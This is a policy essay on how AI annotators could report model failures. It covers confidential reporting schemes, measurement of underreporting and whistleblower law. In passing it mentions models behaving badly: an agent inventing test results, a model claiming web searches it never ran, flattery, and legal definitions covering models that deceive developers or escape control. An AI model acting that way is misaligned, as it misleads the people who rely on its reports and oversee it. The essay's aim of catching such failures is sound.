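An independent body would receive reports from annotators at any vendor, about any AI company's models. It would have no power to fire anyone, end a contract or impose a fine. AI companies could fund it together, much as the FAA funds ASRS, as long as none could withdraw its money over an unwelcome report.

The main advantage over a company's own channel is that warnings could be shared between companies. Flaws in one AI system often turn up in others with similar training data or designs, as Ruth Appel of Stanford points out in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025). If raters at one company noticed an agent inventing test results, the receiver could warn other companies to look for the same thing. The two kinds of channel can also work together, as in aviation, where many airlines run their own reporting programmes and send copies of the reports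 to NASA.

For this to work, AI companies and vendors would have to make an exception in their confidentiality agreements and promise not to try to identify reporters. They would also have to give the receiver access to their models, because removing names protects an annotator much less than it protects a pilot. NASA can replace an airport's name with "ZZZ" and still explain what happened, but a report about a model has to include the prompt and the output, and the vendor's records show who worked on that prompt.

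The receiver could avoid this problem by reproducing the failure. Its staff would try similar prompts on the same model version and send the company one of the new examples instead of the original. If the failure didn't recur, they could explain the risk to the annotator and ask whether to send the original anyway.

| Part of the report | What the annotator provides | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|
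| Model version | A project code, since many raters don't know which model they are reading | Looks up the version in a confidential list from the AI company |
| Prompt | The full text, with any earlier messages or files | Writes similar prompts and tests them |
| Output | The exact answer, or the agent's actions | Checks whether the failure recurs and how often |
| Context | The instructions, what seemed wrong and what a safe answer would have been | Removes the vendor's name, exact times and personal details |
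| What prevented harm | The person, safeguard or accident that stopped it | Records whether it would probably work again |

The project code would have to cover many annotators, because a code for a single task would identify the person who did it. The receiver would also have to include the model version, because engineers need it to find the fault. The FAA once agreed to leave out the make and model of aircraft, but ASRS now publishes such details. The drone pilot's record, for example, lists the aircraft as a DJI Mavic 3.

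The workload seems manageable. If each of Mercor's 30,000 contractors filed one report a year, the receiver would get about 115 each working day, compared with the 408 a day that ASRS handled in 2023. Speed is a bigger problem, because five working days would be too long to wait before someone first reads a report about an update like GPT-4o's.

### Which AI proposals include annotators

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI. Definitions are part of the problem. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts "near harm" as well as harm, while the OECD's definition and the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident require actual harm. California's law mostly covers harm, but it includes some cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that greatly increases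 risk.

Sidhu and colleagues want wider monitoring, with contributions from users, auditors and researchers. But their discussion of monitoring deliberately leaves out testing before release, where much annotation work takes place. It would not cover a report from a rater who caught an unreleased model giving the wrong medicine dose. They also ask whether repeated failures should count as one incident or many. For annotators' reports, it would make sense to keep one record per fault and list each time it appeared.

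*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cites ASRS as an example of confidential reporting. It recommends requiring developers to report certain events and letting users report voluntarily. It would start with a short, precise list of harms, because some earlier systems collected so much that the important reports got lost. A short list makes sense for a legal duty, but it would exclude the oddities that an early warning system most needs. Reynard found that reports that seemed trivial alone could point to a serious problem when analysts combined them, as the first few mentions of goblins did at OpenAI. A voluntary channel can accept such reports and sort them later.

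Annotators have no specific place in that plan. Bommasani and colleagues ask whether whistleblower protection should extend to contractors but don't settle the question. They note that broader coverage could improve accountability but would cost developers more.

The proposal Stanford HAI describes would give outsiders a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for good-faith testing, and a "Disclosure Coordination Center" to pass reports to every affected company and track the response. Shayne Longpre, one of the researchers behind it, says flaws now tend to disappear into a developer's inbox or end up on social media. The plan is for independent third parties, because in-house teams and approved contractors have missed too much. Annotators don't fit well as either outsiders or insiders. They are contractors, but unlike specialist testers, most aren't assigned to look for new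 flaws and have no contact with the developer.

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hospitals review AI errors and near misses the way surgeons review deaths and complications, in meetings that don't assign blame. A clinician would report the prompt, the output and what a safe answer would have been. Investigators would add the model version and logs if they could get them, and a review group would make someone responsible for a fix. In one example, an AI system accepts a record of daily doses of methotrexate, a drug that can be very dangerous if a patient takes a weekly dose every day. The proposed fixes include an automatic check of the dosing frequency.

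Two reviewers classified five such cases identically on every point, but both had helped write the framework and the cases were illustrations, so their agreement is weak evidence that the framework would work in a busy hospital. The reporters are clinicians using AI tools, not annotators, but the review method would suit annotators' reports well because the person who saw the failure reports only what they know and others do the technical investigation.

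None of these proposals gives annotators their own reporting role. The disclosure centre would need the least change to include them, because it already involves a standard form and a way to warn several companies at once. Its organisers could accept reports from people under contract and adopt NASA's practice of removing the reporter's identity before passing a report on.

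## How much goes unreported, and how to measure it

NASA can count the reports pilots send it, but not the events they never report. An AI company that collected reports from annotators would have the same problem. If it got no reports for a month, the model might be working well, or annotators might have noticed problems and kept quiet. Researchers have spent decades measuring how many workplace injuries go unreported, and some of their methods would also work for annotators.

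### Reporting as a series of filters

*Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance* (Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman, 2002) uses a model adapted from Australian research to trace how an injury reaches official US statistics. Each step is a filter that stops some cases. A worker has to notice the injury, connect it to the job, decide that reporting it is worth the trouble and tell a supervisor. The supervisor has to believe the worker. The injury has to lead to a day off, lighter duties or medical treatment, and the supervisor has to enter it in the company's log. Finally, the government's annual survey has to include that log in its sample.

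Write $q_k$ for the chance that a case gets through filter $k$, given that it got through all the filters before it. With $K$ filters, the chance that an injury reaches the statistics is:

$$q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_K$$

Statisticians choose the sample, so they know the last of these chances and can correct for it, but they don't know the other seven. If each of those seven were 90%, only 48% of injuries would reach the logs. The real loss is uncertain, but *Self-Reported Work-Related Injury or Illness* (Marcum, Chin and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that the survey misses 20% to 70% of cases compared with workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for treatment and lost wages after an injury at work. Compensation records are also incomplete.

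For annotators, the formula for catching a rare failure already includes $p$, the share of outputs with the failure, and $s$, the chance that a rater who sees it recognises it. Let $r$ be the chance that a recognised failure leads to a report that reaches the AI company. The chance of at least one report from $n$ outputs is then:

$$1-(1-psr)^n$$

In the earlier example, with $p$ at 1 in 10,000, $s$ at 0.2 and 20,000 ratings, the chance that anyone recognised the failure was about 33%. If only one recognised failure in ten leads to a report, the chance of any report falls to about 4%. The company would need 200,000 ratings to get back to 33%.

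Filters reduce the number of recorded cases and also raise the share of severe ones, because serious injuries get through more easily. A company that relied on flags could likewise hear about most of its model's dangerous answers but almost none of its odd habits, such as the goblins in ChatGPT.

Azaroff and colleagues collected studies of each filter. In one study, more than 85% of 98 employees at several industrial sites had a work-related injury or illness, and 30% had lost work time or worked under restrictions because of it. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a problem. The employees feared discipline or a reputation for complaining, and their company aimed for zero reported injuries and rewarded low numbers.

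Cases can also go unrecorded after a worker has reported them. Researchers found that official logs at 16 semiconductor sites omitted 40 of the 101 cases that belonged in them, even though the sites' owners took record-keeping unusually seriously. At a plastics plant, the human resources manager logged only injuries that required hospital care, cost more than $200 to treat or led to three doctor's appointments. A vendor that wants its client to think a project is going smoothly has a similar reason to limit which flags it passes on.

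Even SENSOR, the American network of doctors who report occupational disease, missed cases this way. A review of 67 asthma patients' charts in Massachusetts identified 14 whose asthma was related to work. Doctors had asked only two of the 14 about their jobs and had reported none of them to SENSOR.

### What people leave unreported

*Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 US studies and found that 20% to 91% of workers did not report an injury or illness. The range was 20% to 74% for reports to management and 25% to 91% for compensation claims.

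The studies measured such different things that an average would mean little. The 91% comes from nursing home workers who had had low back pain in the previous three months and didn't claim compensation. The 20% comes from apprentice carpenters looking back over their whole careers, who may have remembered only their worst injuries. The share that goes unreported also depends on severity. Among Michigan workers with diagnosed repetitive strain, 74% made no claim, compared with 25% of those who missed more than a week of work.

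Workers gave five main reasons for not reporting:

- They feared losing work, missing a promotion or getting a name as a complainer.
- Reporting took too much time and effort.
- They didn't know how to report, or whom to tell.
- They thought the injury was minor or simply part of the job.
- They doubted that a report would help or stay confidential.

In the review, fear came up in all twelve studies that asked for reasons for not reporting. But annotators may be especially likely to see a failure as part of the job, since companies pay them to read bad answers.

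Fear of dismissal can't be the whole explanation, because people in secure professions also leave a great deal unreported. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) brings together 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reports of harmful drug reactions with intensive searches for them. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

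García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, reviewed 65 later studies to find out why reactions go unreported. In 86% of them, health professionals didn't know what to report or how, or believed that only serious reactions counted. In 85%, they put off reporting, lacked time or lost interest. The belief that a drug's serious side effects are already well known by the time it is on sale came up in nearly half of the studies. A rater who assumes that the engineers have already noticed a problem makes the same mistake. In 45% of the studies, professionals feared looking ridiculous for reporting a mere suspicion, and early warnings are usually suspicions.

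Hospital figures help to distinguish problems that staff don't recognize as reportable from those they recognize but don't report. In 2012, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services checked whether hospitals' own reporting systems had captured known cases of harm to Medicare patients. The resulting report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that the systems had captured 14% of the cases. According to hospital administrators, staff hadn't considered another 61% reportable. The remaining 25% were events that staff usually reported but hadn't on that occasion.

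Staff considered about 39 of every 100 harmful events reportable and reported 14 of those, or 36%. If they had reported every event they considered reportable, the share of harmful events reported would have risen from 14% to only 39%. To capture the rest, staff would have needed a broader understanding of what to report.

A follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), found that hospitals still missed half of harm events, often because they defined harm too narrowly. Part of the apparent improvement may have come about because the inspectors this time included hospitals' other surveillance systems as well as incident reports.

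*Global reporting and underreporting of occupational diseases* puts the share of occupational disease that goes unreported worldwide at 50% to 95%. This range deserves little weight because only two of the review's 127 studies measured underreporting, one for cancer in Denmark in the 1980s and the other for all occupational diseases in Mexico. The Danish figures are also inconsistent. The review lists 78 reported cases and 178 unreported ones, which would make the unreported share 70%, but it gives that share as 50%.

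However, two surveys suggest that most people do report a problem when it is sudden and obvious. NIOSH began both in 2010, interviewing American emergency department patients by telephone. In one, 99% of 401 people injured at work said they had told their employer. In the other, which had 2,598 respondents, the figure was 96% among those who weren't self-employed. Both surveys had low response rates, and an injury that sends someone to an emergency department is hard to hide. Telling an employer also gets a case through only the first four of the eight filters.

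Nobody seems to have published a reporting rate for annotators, so the one in ten used above is an assumption. The table applies rates from other groups to the same example to show how much this assumption matters.

| Who should report what | Share reported | Chance of any report in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Health professionals, harmful drug reactions | 6% | 2% |
| Hospital staff, harm to patients (2012) | 14% | 5% |
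| Las Vegas hotel cleaners, pain from work | 33% | 12% |
| Surgeons in training, needlestick injuries | 49% | 18% |
| Emergency patients, injuries at work | 96% | 32% |

The top two rows are probably too pessimistic, because those rates include events that nobody recognised as reportable, which the example already accounts for. Using the 36% for hospital staff instead would raise their chance from 5% to 13%.

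### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

Because reviewers had searched for harm independently, the inspector general could measure what hospitals missed. Without such a search, researchers can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing from the overlap between two incomplete lists. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. The Danish biologist Carl Georg Johannes Petersen used it in the 1890s to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord. If you mark and release some fish, and later find marks on a tenth of a new catch, your first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

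Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries*, applied the method to workplace injuries in Sweden in 2013. Employers must report an injury to a national register once an employee tells them about it. Workers can also report directly to an insurance company owned by employers' organisations and trade unions. The register had 70,063 injuries and the insurer had 44,075. Both lists included 31,189 of the same injuries, so there were 82,949 different injuries in total.

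The register had 31,189 of the insurer's 44,075 cases, or 70.8%. If the lists are independent, the register should also have about 70.8% of all injuries, including those the insurer never heard about. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the lengths of the lists and $m$ for the overlap, the estimated total is:

$$N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{70{,}063\times 44{,}075}{31{,}189}\approx 99{,}010$$

Subtracting the 82,949 known injuries leaves about 16,060 that neither list caught, or 16% of the total. The paper's text gives 13,522, which comes from multiplying the percentage missed in each group of workers by that group's observed injuries. But the percentages are shares of the estimated total, which is larger, so 16,060 is the better figure.

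Kreshpaj and colleagues scored how precarious each worker's employment was, based on job insecurity and low income. Neither list included 22.6% of injuries to precarious workers, 17.6% of those in a borderline group and 15.0% of those to workers in secure jobs. The lists missed a smaller share of serious injuries. Among precarious workers, the share missed fell from 25.6% for injuries without hospital or specialist care to 7.3% for those that led to a hospital stay. Among workers in secure jobs, it fell from 16.8% to 2.9%.

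Contract type alone made no difference. The lists missed 16.8% of injuries to agency workers and 16.2% of injuries to people employed directly, a gap well within the margin of error. Instability did matter. The lists missed 20.0% of injuries to workers in unstable positions, compared with 15.4% for those in stable ones. For annotators, this suggests that not knowing whether there will be work next month may be a bigger deterrent to reporting than working through a vendor. But the study left out self-employed people and companies with fewer than ten employees, so it doesn't cover freelancers, who do much of the annotation work.

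Good pay didn't guarantee reporting either. The lists missed 21.9% of injuries among people earning more than twice the median income and 21.6% among those earning less than 60% of it. Kreshpaj and colleagues suggest that highly paid workers may not bother to report an injury that doesn't stop them working. A lawyer paid $400 an hour to rate a model's legal answers could easily feel the same about a small fault.

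### When the lists are not independent

The method works only if appearing on one list doesn't change a case's chance of appearing on the other. Suppose there are 1,000 injuries and each list includes 500. If the lists are independent, they should share about 250 cases, and the formula gives the correct total of 1,000. If a supervisor who reports an injury also helps the worker file an insurance claim, the overlap might be 400, and the formula would give only 625. If workers tend to use one system or the other, the overlap might be 200 and the estimate 1,250.

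Lists can also depend on each other even when the people who keep them have no contact. Severe injuries are more likely to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too small. Researchers can reduce this problem by estimating each level of severity separately and adding up the results. With the Swedish figures, this gives about 99,300 injuries, hardly more than before, so severity caused little bias there. Cases that could never appear on either list, such as model failures that nobody can recognise, are a worse problem because the overlap can't reveal them.

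A Norwegian study offers a rare check on the method. Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022), in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, studied deaths from work injuries between 2000 and 2003. The labour inspectorate had 171 deaths and the cause-of-death register had 141, with 98 on both lists, which gives an estimate of 246. When the researchers combined these lists with two others, they found exactly 246 deaths. Replacing the cause-of-death register with a public compensation register raised the estimate to 265.

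The exact match was partly luck, and some deaths may have been missing from all four lists. The result is still good evidence that two lists can give a close estimate. Even for deaths, which employers must report by law, the inspectorate's list was missing 30%.

### A random check of rated outputs

An AI company could use annotators' flags as one list, but it would need to choose the other carefully. User complaints would be a poor choice because obvious failures would appear on both lists, and users never see the unreleased versions that annotators often work on.

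A random sample solves most of this problem. If the company draws the second list at random, that list will be independent of the flags by design. The first list then doesn't have to be representative, according to *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025). Statisticians call the random list an "anchor stream". According to *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022), using one to track infections in a closed community requires that people learn they were selected only after the chance to volunteer for a test has passed, that nearly everyone selected takes part, and that the test makes no errors.

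For example, suppose annotators rate 20,000 outputs and engineers confirm that 120 of their flags describe real failures. The company then gives experts 2,000 of the outputs, chosen at random, without revealing which ones annotators flagged. The experts find 40 failures, of which annotators had flagged 12.

That leaves 28 unflagged failures in a tenth of the outputs, so there are probably about 280 in the full set. Adding the 120 failures that annotators flagged gives a total of 400, of which they flagged 30%. The two-list formula gives the same total, since 120 × 40 ÷ 12 is 400. This estimate could be off by about 100 in either direction by chance.

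Experts make mistakes too. If they missed a third of the failures at random, they would find about 19 unflagged and 8 flagged failures. Scaling up from the sample would then give only about 310 failures, but the two-list formula would still give 400, because the overlap would shrink in proportion. If the experts missed the same subtle failures as the annotators, both estimates would be too low. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) deals with the equivalent problem in medicine, where a test's known error rates can help correct the count.

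The company must also match the lists correctly. The Swedish researchers treated reports about the same person within a week of each other as one injury. Individual outputs are easier to match because each can have its own number, but matching kinds of failure takes judgment. Someone has to decide whether one reader's "invented source" is the same fault as another's "fake court case". Missing a true match makes the overlap too small and the estimated total too large.

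The main limit of a random check is that it works only for fairly common failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 outputs, a sample of 2,000 has an 18% chance of containing even one example.

### Planting known failures

For rare failures, the company can extend the rater panel's planted examples to the whole rating queue and count how many are flagged. OpenAI researchers tried part of this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They inserted bugs into a model's code and measured how often contractors caught them when writing critiques. AI critics caught many more of the bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each task. Some contractors lacked the specialist knowledge they needed.

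That experiment measured whether contractors recognize faults, because finding faults was their task. To measure whether they report them, the company would have to plant the failure in a task whose instructions ask about something else. The invented web search in the earlier tone comparison would work, as long as the rater could see the log.

The company could estimate each filter separately by tracking each planted failure. Suppose it plants 200 failures and receives 16 flags, a rate of 8%. It shows the same failures to a similar group of annotators and asks directly whether anything is wrong, and they identify the fault 40% of the time. It also checks the vendor's records and finds that the original group wrote 30 comments about the failures.

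| Stage | Number | Share passing this filter |
|---|---|---|
| Planted in the queue | 200 | |
| Recognised (estimated from the second group) | 80 | 40% |
| Reported to the vendor | 30 | 38% |
| Received by the AI company | 16 | 53% |

In this example, the vendor stopped 14 of the 30 comments, and the company could fix that without changing how the annotators behave. The 40% is probably too high, because people look harder for faults when asked about them. If so, the true reporting rate among those who noticed is higher than 38%.

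The company would have to keep planted outputs out of its training data. It should also avoid planting distressing material, because a test doesn't justify exposing someone to it.

### What planted failures cannot measure

Planted failures test how annotators respond to faults that somebody at the company has already imagined, so they can't show how often annotators would report new ones, which are the main reason for having an early warning system. A company can estimate this better by asking outsiders to design some of the failures, or by planting recently discovered ones that annotators haven't heard about. But annotators may still recognise an invented source far more easily than a strange change in how a model reasons.

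The company also can't use planted answers to measure how often real failures occur, since it decides how many to plant. A single planted answer isn't a good test for patterns that appear only across many answers. The company could plant a series of answers that share an odd pattern, but the same annotator would have to see them all.

Annotators who know about planted failures may read more carefully, which would be welcome but would make the measured rate too high for any period without tests. They may also assume that every strange answer is a test. If they can lose work for missing one, they will flag anything doubtful. Otherwise, they may see no need to report a real failure that looks like a test.

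Reporting rates measured with harmless planted errors are likely to be too high for the problems that are most awkward to report. An annotator who readily flags a fake citation may stay silent about sexual content that the client seems to want, or about instructions that reward bad answers.

A confidential survey can cover some of these cases because it isn't limited to planted problems. Most of the studies that Kyung and colleagues reviewed used this method, asking people whether they had been hurt and whether they had told anyone. The length of time the survey covers matters because people forget minor events over years, while a few weeks may be too short to include any. Respondents can describe only what they noticed, so a survey can measure how often they report the problems they notice but not how many they miss.

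Azaroff and colleagues recommend that such surveys be run by organisations that vulnerable workers already know and trust, because those workers may not cooperate with a government agency. Annotators who are afraid to flag a problem might be just as wary of a questionnaire from their vendor. The union and the advocacy group that surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025 could ask workers what worrying model behaviour they had seen in the past month and whom, if anyone, they had told.

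## Rewards, penalties and legal protection for people who report

Many of the reasons people give for not reporting a problem concern what they would lose by reporting it. An AI company could offset those losses by paying for reports, or reduce them by changing annotators' terms of work. Lawmakers could forbid employers to punish people who report. The best evidence on payment comes from medicine, where health agencies have long tried to get more reports of harmful drug reactions.

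### Paying doctors and pharmacists to report

In a Swedish trial, doctors in one county received two lottery tickets with the usual reply whenever they reported a suspected drug reaction, while doctors in a second county received only the reply. Over six months, the lottery county sent 57 reports, 59% more than in the same period a year earlier. The other county sent 49, about as many as before. The tickets don't seem to have attracted trivial reports, since 40% of the reactions reported in the lottery county were serious, compared with 32% in the other.

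This evidence is weaker than it looks because the lottery county must have started from about 36 reports. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce such a large gap between the two counties' trends about one time in nine. But other studies support the same conclusion. In 1990, for example, John Feely and colleagues reported that a small fee also increased reporting by doctors in Ireland.

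*Interventions to improve spontaneous adverse drug reaction reporting by healthcare professionals* (Paudyal, Al-hamid et al., 2020) reviewed 28 studies, including the lottery trial. In Saudi Arabia, reports rose by 379% after a programme offered extra leave, letters of appreciation and an employee-of-the-month award for the most frequent reporter. A Chinese scheme that combined rewards with penalties raised reports by 855%. It also counted staff reporting in the performance evaluations of hospital and department heads. An AI company could try something similar with vendors, whose managers now have more reason to hold back a flag than to pass it on. But managers with a target to meet might demand flags even when raters had nothing to report.

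Most of these studies were of low quality. The seven randomised trials in the review all tested education, and none tested payment. Paudyal and colleagues pooled five of them and found that education increased reports about 3.5 times. In one Portuguese trial, a one-hour visit from a pharmacist raised reporting almost sixfold over four months, although the increase came from community pharmacists and not hospital pharmacists. Two Swedish trials of letters or emails found no clear increase in reports.

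*Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals*, a later review by Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues (2024), reached similar conclusions. It found that a training session with a reminder card and a report form roughly tripled the number of reports, and that reports of unexpected reactions rose nearly fivefold. The second result is encouraging for early warning, because an unexpected reaction is medicine's nearest equivalent to a new kind of model failure. The reviewers rated this evidence as low-certainty, and the evidence on financial incentives was too poor to show whether they increase reporting.

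No study in that review counted false reports, so nobody knows how much extra reading the additional reports caused. Reports with strong evidence that the drug was to blame rose about 2.5-fold while the total tripled, so their share may have fallen by about a sixth, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

The effects can also fade. *The Role of an Interventional Program for Improving Pharmacovigilance* describes a children's hospital programme that increased reporting while it lasted. Reports then declined, and twelve months later the medical team was receiving none. An AI company that trained its annotators only once, at the start of a project, could see a similar decline.

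People's answers about what would motivate them to report differ from the trial results. In the lottery county, 80% of the doctors who answered a questionnaire didn't think a small bonus would help. In *Spontaneous adverse drug reaction reporting*, a survey of Egyptian pharmacists, 60% said payment would motivate them, but 93% said they would be motivated by knowing what happened after they reported a case. About 65% of the Australian pharmacists in *Community pharmacists’ knowledge and perspectives of reporting adverse drug reactions in Australia* thought payment would encourage them, while 92% wanted software that filled in the patient's details.

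People may be reluctant to admit that money matters to them, so these figures probably understate its effect. But they do seem to want a reply. A Ugandan health worker quoted in *Understanding causes of incomplete reports of adverse drug reactions* had reported many patients' loss of libido on a new HIV drug, saw no result, and eventually stopped reporting.

In *Barriers and Facilitators Influencing Real-time and Digital-Based Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, a pharmacist explained that the boss didn't want staff filling in reports that brought in no money while customers went elsewhere. This reason for paying people who report applies directly to annotators. Even a token payment would recognise that the forms take time.

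### Bonuses for having nothing to report

Some rewards discourage reporting. Many employers give workers a prize or bonus if nobody gets hurt for a set period. A worker who cuts a hand can then keep the bonus by hiding the injury, and if the whole team shares the bonus, colleagues also have a reason to want the injury hidden.

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, estimated in 2012 that 22% of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low injury rates. It found little research on how these schemes affected reporting, but experts told it the schemes could discourage workers from reporting injuries. Some schemes instead reward safe behaviour, such as pointing out a hazard, which gives workers no reason to hide an injury.

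In 2016 the US workplace safety regulator issued a rule against retaliating against workers who report injuries, and warned that taking away a bonus because someone had reported an injury could break the rule. In 2018 it softened its position, saying employers could reward low injury rates if they also took steps to keep people reporting, such as rewarding workers who identified hazards.

Vendors can create the same problem without meaning to. If a team leader earns a bonus for delivering every batch on time with few queries, each flag puts the bonus at risk. An AI company could ask to see the bonus rules before signing a contract, and could refuse to count queries or flags against a team.

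### Bounties and worthless reports

An alternative is to pay a bounty for each confirmed failure. Software companies have long paid outsiders this way for finding security flaws, but bounties can attract false reports. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, wrote that more than 15% of the security reports the project received used to describe real vulnerabilities, but that fewer than 5% did in 2025, as people sent in plausible nonsense written by AI. The developers went from reading about seven reports for each real flaw to reading more than 20. Stenberg ended the payments in January 2026.

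AI tools can also find real bugs, and in 2025 a researcher used several of them to find dozens in curl. The bounty's weakness was that it paid the same for a careful report as for a lucky guess, at a time when guesses took almost no effort to produce.

The same arithmetic would apply to annotators. If a flag costs someone $c$ in unpaid time and the company confirms a share $a$ of such flags, a bounty $b$ covers the cost only if:

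$$b \ge \frac{c}{a}$$

A careful annotator earning $15 an hour who spends ten minutes on a flag gives up $2.50 in pay. If the company confirms 30% of careful flags, the bounty must be at least $8.33 to cover that loss. But someone who pastes in AI-written text in 30 seconds gives up only 12.5 cents, and would profit from an $8.33 bounty if the company confirmed more than 1.5% of those flags. Any bounty large enough to compensate careful annotators fairly is therefore likely to attract people who submit AI-written flags.

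An annotation channel is better protected against abuse than a public bounty. The company, or at least its vendor, knows who the annotators are, and the company can check that the flagged output exists. It can also avoid paying per report, as in the rater panel described earlier.

### What a flag costs an annotator

Suppose a task pays $3.75 and should take 15 minutes. That is $15 an hour, the median wage US data workers reported. An annotator who stops for ten minutes to write a flag loses $2.50, or two-thirds of the pay for a task, while a lawyer earning $400 an hour would lose $67 in the same time. If the task's timer keeps running, the task takes 25 minutes and the annotator earns $9 an hour. On Google's two- or three-minute rating tasks, one flag takes as long as at least three tasks.

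Annotators paid by the hour don't directly lose pay when they stop to report a problem, but they may fall behind a time target. Raters who risk an automatic lockout for being slow, as Stackhouse described, would be unwise to write anything the task didn't ask for.

Quality scores are another risk because annotators can lose work if they do badly on hidden test items. Suppose a vendor allows five wrong answers in 50 test items. An annotator who has already made five honest mistakes then gets a test item with two model responses, both describing a web search the model never ran. The expected answer is that the first response is slightly better. Giving both the lowest score would be reasonable, but the annotator could lose the job for it. The vendor could solve this by leaving flagged items out of the score until someone has read the flag.

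The largest cost is the risk of losing the work. The median worker in the union survey earned about $435 a week, so eight weeks without work would cost $3,480. If a flag raises the chance of that loss by 1 in 1,400, it costs as much on average as the ten minutes of lost time. If it raises the chance by 1 in 100, the average cost is about $35, or 14 times as much. The true increase in risk is unknown, but even a slight fear of dismissal could matter far more to an annotator than the lost time.

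The fear has some basis. In September 2025, WIRED reported that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people working on Google's AI products, in at least two rounds and without warning, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Google replied that the workers were employed by GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, which were responsible for their conditions. The timing doesn't prove retaliation, and the layoffs weren't about flags workers had raised. But workers saw how quickly the work could end, and that Google did not consider itself their employer.

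Freelancers have even less security, because a platform can stop offering them tasks without dismissing them or giving a reason. Someone whose tasks stop a week after they submit a critical report has little chance of proving that the two are connected.

Confidentiality agreements also worry people, although US law limits their effect. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person is immune from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity covers contractors, but it doesn't stop a vendor from ending their work, and it doesn't apply when a model has behaved strangely but nobody is suspected of breaking a law.

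### California's two tiers

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, is the best-known American law protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. It applies to "frontier developers", which are those that have trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a January 2026 analysis by the legal research group LawAI, lists OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers.

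Earlier versions of the bill would have protected more people. *SB 53* (2025), a July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says the bill then covered contractors as well as employees. The bill would also have barred developers from using contracts to stop a supplier's staff from reporting a catastrophic risk to the authorities, if the supplier's services related to assessing or managing such risks. This ban would have helped a vendor's red-teamers who tested whether a model could design weapons, but probably not someone who compared two answers for tone.

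In early September, the legislature removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protection and dropped a requirement for independent audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its second analysis that third parties "such as red-teamers or auditors" had therefore lost that protection. When SF Public Press, a local news organisation, asked the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, to explain the late changes, he said he couldn't recall the details.

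The law that passed, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, protects two groups of employees. The first group, "covered employees", are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model causing someone's death after its developer has lost control of it. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law.

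It is unclear who belongs to this group. LawAI suggests that a court could read the definition to cover everyone who works on information security, or only the part of a safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. The definition also doesn't say who must employ the person, so a vendor's red-teamer could try to claim protection. The committee's analysis would count against that claim, and this part of the law restrains only the developer.

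The second group is much larger, because California's general whistleblower law protects all employees who report a violation of the law to a government agency or to someone with authority over them. SB 53 created new duties for developers, such as reporting critical safety incidents and not making false statements about catastrophic risk, so the general law now protects any employee who reports a breach of those duties.

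A vendor's rater may belong to this second group. State courts have interpreted the general law to cover reports of wrongdoing by other parties as well as by the employer. If GlobalLogic dismissed an employee in California for telling the authorities that an AI company had concealed a critical safety incident, the employee would therefore probably have a claim against GlobalLogic. A claim against the AI company would be harder to make because it is not the rater's employer, even though it could ask for the rater's removal from the project.

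A freelancer gets neither protection unless they convince a court that they are really an employee. California law makes this easier than most, because it presumes that workers are employees unless the hiring firm shows otherwise. In May 2025, workers sued Surge AI, which recruits annotators through its DataAnnotation platform, alleging that it had misclassified them as contractors. The company called the suit meritless. Cases like this are mostly about wages, but they could also decide whether thousands of annotators have any whistleblower protection.

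| Who reports | A catastrophic danger, with no law broken | A violation of the law | An ordinary model failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company's safety employee | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI company's other employees | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Vendor's employee | Probably not | Probably, but only against the vendor | No |
| Freelancer | No | Only if a court treats them as an employee | No |

The last column matters most for early warning. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also help to make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escape its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that told parents to give children ten times the correct dose of a medicine might kill hundreds of people,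 but it wouldn't meet this definition, because the deaths would be separate incidents and bad medical advice isn't on the list. GPT-4o's flattery and ChatGPT's goblins also fall far short of the definition.

The law can protect a covered employee before harm occurs, contrary to what SF Public Press says. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, and doesn't have to predict the number of deaths correctly. The harm threshold could still deter people from reporting. LawAI points out that the exact harm from a new AI risk is extremely difficult to calculate, and that significant harm to one person can be enough under New York's law.

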